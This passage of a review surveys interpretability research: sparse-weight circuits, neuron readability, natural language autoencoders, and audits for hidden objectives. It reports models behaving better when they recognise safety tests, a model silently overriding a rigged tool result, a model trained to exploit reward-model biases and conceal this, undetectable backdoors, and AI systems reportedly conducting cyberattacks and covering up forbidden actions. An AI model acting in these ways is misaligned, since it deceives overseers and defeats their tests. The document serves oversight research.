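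Errors build up when the method replaces matrices throughout a model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44, but the researchers were then explaining weights they had partly retrained. Yan and colleagues also warn that the pieces depend on the starting point, the sample data and the sparsity level, so a circuit built from them is neither unique nor complete.

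One version of the method uses no data and is fitted only to the original weights. At 75 percent sparsity, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for a version that also used sample activations. But the second version preserved the model's predictions better, because it used its limited connections for the kinds of input that the matrix receives in practice.

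## Networks with readable weights, trained for it or readable already

Parameter decomposition starts with a finished network and looks for readable parts in its weights. A more direct approach is to train a network with so few connections that people can follow them one by one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers that predict Python code. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. If the residual stream has 2,000 entries, a neuron reads from about two of them on average, so the network can't easily spread one concept over many places.

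### Training and pruning

The training differs from the usual procedure mainly in that, after every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations non-zero.

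They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The nodes of a circuit are very small here. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single entry of the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight. The search works like this:

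1. Give every node a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training text.
2. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to lower both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switch that is only ever on or off has no useful gradient, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
3. Count the edges between the remaining nodes.

The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary dense models (which have almost no zero weights) that predicted Python equally well. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

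The main test still removes everything outside the circuit at once. The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost her crown" passed a test like this and then failed when an optimiser chose what to remove. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would need a stricter test. The comparison between sparse and dense models is more reliable because it used the same test for both.

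### Closing a quotation

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a quotation has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is high, and copies the value from there. If the head puts 90 percent of its attention on the mark and the value is +1 or −1, it writes +0.9 or −0.9. A positive number makes a double mark more likely to come next, and a negative number a single mark.

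This explanation is complete only for this task. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. When the researchers checked the nodes on general Python code, some had exactly the same meaning as in the task and others did not.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head attends equally to every earlier token, so it averages a signal that is high at each opening bracket. A later head predicts "]]" if this average exceeds a threshold.

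Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. The hypothetical figures below use a signal of 1 at each opening bracket, 0 elsewhere, and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
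| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The errors are strong evidence for the explanation, since nobody had used long lists to find the circuit. They are weaker evidence that the dense models contain the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the text would fail in the same way.

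The bracket circuit is also messier than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

They examined a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives it its value. When the name appears again, a second head finds that copy and retrieves the type. This resembles the induction mechanism, in which a later head also matches information written by an earlier one. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team chose them because they looked simple.

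### Costs and bridges

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Part of the waste comes from neurons that stop responding during training, which better methods might fix. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones.

Making the network wider without adding non-zero weights improved its predictions and circuits. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to learn from such a model which patterns to look for in larger dense models.

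They also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with "bridges", which translate activations between the models before each attention and MLP layer. During training, some runs start in one model and finish in the other, and the loss penalises outputs that differ from the dense model's.

In one test, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat "return True", which ends a line, more like "while True", which needs a colon, but the effect was smaller.

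These results are preliminary. The dense model had only four layers, and although the edits show that the translated directions affect its output, they don't show that it reaches its answers by the same steps as the sparse model. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it can have the same sorts of error. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on an important type of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

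### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can cover a weight's effects on all of a model's usual text. They tested non-zero weights in MLP layers as follows:

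1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".
3. Score every rule with two checks and keep the best.
4. Test that rule again on new text.

The first check, called recovery, switches the weight back on only where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with it on only where the rule applies, then

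$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}.$$

The second check, called inverse, repeats the calculation with the weight on only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, and restoring it only elsewhere leaves 0.0008. Recovery is then 0.9 and inverse is 0.2. The weight passes because recovery must be at least 0.75 and inverse at most 0.25. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens.

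The strictest version of the test used ten new samples of text and required the average score to pass reliably. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
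| Dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column alone would have been badly misleading. In Pythia, 12 percent of weights seemed to have a good description, but almost none of these passed the strictest test. With 100 candidate rules per weight, some will fit the original text by luck.

Sparse models still did better than dense ones when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights of similar importance. This check was needed because few weights in the dense models had large effects, so the difference might have arisen only because most of their effects were too small to measure. The pair of models trained on stories provides the fairest comparison.

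Most weights in the sparse models still failed, and even among those with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed the strictest test. A description that passes also covers only *when* a weight matters. One weight in the stories model matters around words such as "called" and "shouted", but that doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the prediction or how it works with other weights.

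### The claim that ordinary networks are already readable

Neurons may be a better unit than single weights for studying a dense network. If each neuron had one clear meaning, a weight between two neurons would stand for a single connection between their meanings. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped write *Zoom In*, now believes that most neurons come close to this. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder.

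The best-known example of a neuron with unrelated meanings is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had looked for a feature that cats and cars share and found none. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press, describes Cammarata's new answer, a V shape. The neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to jets of water from fireboats. Round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its activation.

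Cammarata partly blames the older tools for the mistake. Researchers used to generate an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible and then interpret the image. The training data contained many cats and dogs, so the generated images included whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to a shape. The new method generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and also shows what drives the neuron in the negative direction.

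The new label is plausible, but a person who looks at enough varied pictures can often find some shape they share. Drawings of plain V shapes and circles would be a good test of the label, just as researchers used drawn curves to check the curve detectors.

Cammarata also rejects the example that introduced superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. In the essay's account, no later neuron recovers a hidden car signal from that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, and pass this information to both car and dog circuits.

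The essay's most striking result comes from retraining InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. This is good evidence that architecture greatly affects readability. It doesn't by itself show that the old neurons were readable all along, although Cammarata thinks that even the worst of them had only expanded to include neighbouring concepts.

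In another experiment, Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader category than the original neurons had. For instance, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated things into the same neuron.

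This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only when they were rarely active. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory may not predict much superposition in this layer. A better test would narrow a layer that detects many rare features.

### What 90 percent means

A neuron's pole is one end of its range, strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata uses preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, to estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

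Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81 percent of neurons have one job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two different jobs, one at each pole.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons as growing like branches and calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. The neuron's history explains why it has these meanings, but a researcher who wants to predict when it will be active still has to know about all the branches.

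Weak activations cause a similar problem. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0.5 on one token in 100. Its weak activations add up to five times as much as its strong ones, so a label based on the strong ones describes only a sixth of its total activity. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on whether weak activations are counted, and treats the 90 percent as a rough guide.

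Labels like these come largely from activations, even though the aim is to make the weights readable. An auditor looks at the texts that activate a neuron and names what they have in common. The network's weights can help check the name, for example by showing which tokens the neuron makes more likely. One of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated functions was predicting that "boat" would come next. The labelling tool missed this because it used only earlier text.

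The labels depend on activations, so the caution about random networks applies here too. Heap and colleagues found that learned features from untrained models could be about as easy to describe as those from trained ones. The 90 percent figure would be more convincing if the same audit gave a much lower one for a copy of Qwen with random weights.

### The dispute

The essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the objections that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an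 unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts's description is close to that of Cammarata, who calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Experiments make its case for vision models more than a hunch, but its case for language models depends on audits whose technical details Cammarata and colleagues had not yet published.

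Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could label every neuron in a network and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer. The Alignment Research Center's network for finding the second largest number has only 16 neurons, and the Center could not fully explain it. The essay's optimism is therefore justified only if good labels make the remaining work much easier, which Potts doubts.

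Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This concession is important because a meaning carried only by a combination would not appear in any single neuron's label.

Other researchers disagree about the neurons themselves. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) described neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread in large language models and built a system to separate those meanings. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer but not in its MLP neurons.

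One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Another is that space is much scarcer in the residual stream. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, so 36,864 neurons write to a stream with only 768 entries. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, so superposition wasn't needed there. This last argument depends on how accurate VPD's pieces are, and they don't reproduce the model's predictions perfectly.

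If Linsefors is right, clean neurons alone would not make the weights easy to read. With 36,864 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, most pairs of neurons in different layers will have a non-zero connection through the residual stream, whether or not the network uses it. The same interference made transcoder weights hard to read.

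## Choosing a method for a question

The right method depends on what someone needs to know about a model and what access they have to it. The table matches seven common questions with the three lines of research.

| Question | Inputs and outputs | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of this input mattered? | Delete parts and compare the outputs | Trace how the influence travelled | No answer without a run |
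| Would another input change the outcome? | Try it, or search for a counterfactual | Ideas for inputs to try | Ideas for inputs to try |
| Where is this information used? | No answer | Patching or ablation | Connections worth testing |
| What was the model computing when it acted? | A chain of thought, which may be incomplete | Attribution graphs, or activations translated into text | An answer for small networks |
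| What will it do on inputs nobody tried? | A surrogate tested on new data | Predictions from a circuit | An algorithm and sometimes a proof, for small networks |
| Can one behaviour be removed? | A check that it has gone | Steering or ablation | Editing the responsible parts |
| Is a hidden behaviour absent? | Failed searches, which are weak evidence | Failed searches, which are weak evidence | A proof, for very small networks |

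The methods also differ in access and cost. The models in the next table are examples from published work, not upper limits.

| Method | Least access | Main cost | Large example | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting parts of an input | Queries that return probabilities | One run per part | 32 billion weights | A score for each part |
| Changing an input or planting a hint | Queries | Two runs per test | GPT-6 Astra | Whether the change affects the output |
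| Activation patching | A run that can be altered | One run per component and prompt pair | 9 billion weights | Which components matter |
| Steering | A run that can be altered | As little as one pair of prompts | Claude Opus 4.6 | A change in behaviour |
| Attribution graph | Activations and weights | Training a second network, then studying each prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steps on one input |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and weights | Training two copies of the model | Claude Mythos Preview | A few paragraphs about one activation |
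| Parameter decomposition | Weights and activations | Training a second network, in one case eight times the model's size | 85 million weights outside the embeddings | Parts to inspect, remove or edit |
| Reading an algorithm by hand | Weights | Researchers' time | Small transformers | A rule for every input |

### Starting with the cheapest test

Someone who wants to know whether another input would change the outcome can run the model on that input. Access to the model's internals may add little. For instance, GPT-6 Astra audited small medical prediction networks as well with queries alone as with their weights.

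Queries can't show where a model uses a piece of information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to find out. Measuring which neurons or learned features are most active requires data but no training. Gradients require extra computation, and probes require labelled examples. All of these methods can narrow the search, but confirming that the model uses what they find requires patching or ablation.

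Researchers can use a circuit to predict what a model will do on new inputs, as they did with the one for counting brackets, but only if the explanation covers enough of what the circuit's components do. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion between researchers, covers one of the best-explained components of GPT-2 small, an attention head that makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. The explanation accounted for 77 percent of the head's effect on the loss over ordinary text. When the researchers also limited the head's queries to the information they thought it used, this fell to between 30 and 40 percent. Someone who tested the explanation only on sentences with an obvious repetition would have missed the gap.

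Ordinary fine-tuning is the baseline for removing a behaviour, and it did better than Bushnaq and colleagues' hand edit when it had enough labelled examples. Either method requires testing the altered model's behaviour to find out whether the change worked and what else it affected.

### Steering against test awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. Sonnet had become much better at recognising the tests, so the score no longer measured how it would behave in real use.

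Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations or subtracts it as the model runs. They found a direction for "this is a test" by comparing activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which took far more research to develop, did not produce a better direction.

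This result is useful even though nobody traced how Sonnet recognises a test. But subtracting a direction can have side effects, which might account for some of the 8 percent. Subtracting a random direction of the same size is a good control, because it disturbs the model about as much without targeting its awareness of the test.

### Turning activations into text

Steering requires researchers to know what they are looking for. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding things they had not thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to translate an activation vector into text and back. The method reads activations without tracing a circuit, and works like this:

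1. Record a residual stream vector $h$ at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give $h$ to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to a second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, which produces a vector $\hat h$.
4. Train the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

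The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, and some early runs began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore started both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the descriptions readable, but they may reflect Opus's assumptions about how models think. Paraphrasing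 the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the copies don't seem to rely much on a hidden code.

False statements are a bigger problem. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common, and further training didn't make them less common. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Readers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for statements about the model's reasoning.

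Interventions provide some evidence. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers took the description from the end of the first line and changed its references from rabbits to mice. They reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half of the time.

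The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this objection. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased the share of odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. But Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

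### What Claude was computing when it ignored a tool

The misreported tool result shows how researchers can combine the method with attribution graphs. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used this stored answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that Opus used its stored answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the features for the tool's 92. The graph is better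 evidence about the mechanism, while the descriptions quickly gave the researchers an idea of what to look for.

The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before Opus wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Opus still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

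### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. It counted 16 percent of responses in a test of destructive coding, where Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

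These rates could be inflated because a response counts as aware if the description of any one of 50 tokens mentions a test. If one description in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, independently of the others, 22 percent of responses would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer. In a separate sample of 50 internal coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

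The rates also moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered Opus towards or away from thinking it was in a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. These results support using the method to compare two tests, but not to measure how strongly Opus believed either was a test. The method can also miss awareness that Opus expresses openly. In a test that gave Opus an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness less often than Opus's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 randomly sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

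The compute required limits how widely anyone can use the method. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. That is less than the 3,800 hours estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, but the 576 hours cover only one layer and exclude the first stage of training. After training, translating every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about five million tokens of description.

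Anthropic has since developed a much lighter tool, the J++ lens, which uses a single matrix per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. The lens is easier to run on every token, but it gives a list of concepts rather than a description in sentences.

Another alternative is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer was a good starting point for training one, but an oracle first trained to reproduce the preceding text was often about as good and took less compute to train. The oracles' scores also changed by up to 10 percent when the researchers reworded a question. An oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone, which the verbalizer can't do because it isn't given a question.

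### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The best way to compare these methods is to train a hidden behavior into a model and see which methods help people find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

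Four teams tried to find the model's objective without knowing what it was. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that greater access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals.

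In later experiments with automated auditors, Bricken and colleagues found that an auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder may have helped mainly by making incriminating text easier to find. If so, it would help little with a model whose training data is unavailable, or whose objective did not come from a few identifiable documents.

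Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general data only. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of reward models' biases, not just list the habits.

When the agent had no access to the training data, it won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a reference to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. For instance, they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for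 the idea that connected the model's habits.

The researchers placed both tools just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. A real auditor would not have known this, and might have chosen the usual position, two-thirds of the way through, and done worse. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained at that position mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. This was reasonable, but the win rates are therefore not comparable with earlier ones.

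Plain search was more effective when the agent had the right data. With only the first-stage training data, which included the invented documents, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder did not help. When the agent also had the data from later training, it did worse because it wrongly assumed the problem came from that data and spent most of its time searching it.

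### Ruling out a hidden behaviour

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective if it usually misses the ones that exist. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit detects one 15 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still 8.6 percent. Ten such audits would lower it to about 2 percent if they were independent, but audits that use the same tools are likely to miss the same things.

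A model may respond to a secret trigger without being able to put the trigger into words. A verbalizer made from the same model to describe its activations could then miss the trigger.

Researchers could instead try to list everything a model computes and confirm that nothing on the list is dangerous. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought that this would require explaining something like 99.9 percent of the model. Another estimated that an explanation covering less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and so might leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous. The first participant replied that the important differences may be concentrated in a few places, which a less complete explanation could cover. If so, researchers would still need to know which places those are.

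Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect by querying the model. In certain simple networks, no efficient examiner can detect the backdoor even with the full weights and training data.

### The dispute over priorities

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole networks or to use partial explanations on practical problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had shifted to practical problems over the past year because it was disappointed with progress on reverse engineering, including its own. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that most existing methods work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, such as large models reasoning at length and using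 tools in complicated environments. Self-repair also makes experiments hard to interpret, and networks trained to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with the best models.

The team recommends choosing a practical goal and a measurable task that tracks it, called a proxy task, such as finding a planted objective. It suggests trying simple methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and developing new ones only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then test what they have found on a task. The team regards full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might prove useful.

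Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, replied that same month with a case for full reverse engineering. Gao argued that understanding a mechanism matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be either honest or pretending to be. Gao also argued that this understanding is more likely to apply to future models than a technique that happens to work on today's. Gao thought that progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits could be measured, which gave the field feedback on its work.

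Other critics argue that a focus on tasks harms research. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that a demand for results within ten years would have served them badly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability against simpler methods on the same task, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it explains anything. It considers natural language autoencoders a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. The objection to their reliability is fair, but the audit results are evidence that they can still be useful.

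A proxy task can also stop measuring what it was chosen for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* points out that the DeepMind team advises researchers to test their proxies but doesn't explain when or how they would notice a failure. In the tests of Sonnet 4.5, a sudden drop to 0 percent made people suspicious, but a gradual decline over several models might have looked like real progress.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour nobody should expect to reduce to a short account of small parts. They recommended studying representations and behaviour at a higher level instead. Commenting on the DeepMind post, Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few leading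 figures.

Their argument is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation that people can hold in their heads. It doesn't rule out a long explanation that computers search and check, or a short one of a single important behaviour. Cammarata, who thinks that most neurons are readable, proposes using AI agents to run experiments on them in large numbers. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the reverse engineering field has the equivalent of only 100 to 200 full-time researchers, so slow progress so far is limited evidence about what a larger effort could achieve.

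Much of the dispute depends on which question matters most. Partial methods have already helped researchers repair a safety test and find faulty training data. But partial explanations cannot rule out a hidden behaviour, and full reverse engineering is one of the few proposals meant to do so. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years may still prefer partial methods, because a complete explanation could arrive too late to be useful.

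Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had substantially shifted its priorities over the previous year, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

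The team's priorities include monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led to the decision. The team is also continuing basic research into how models think and how the effects of training generalise, but no longer only at the level of small components.
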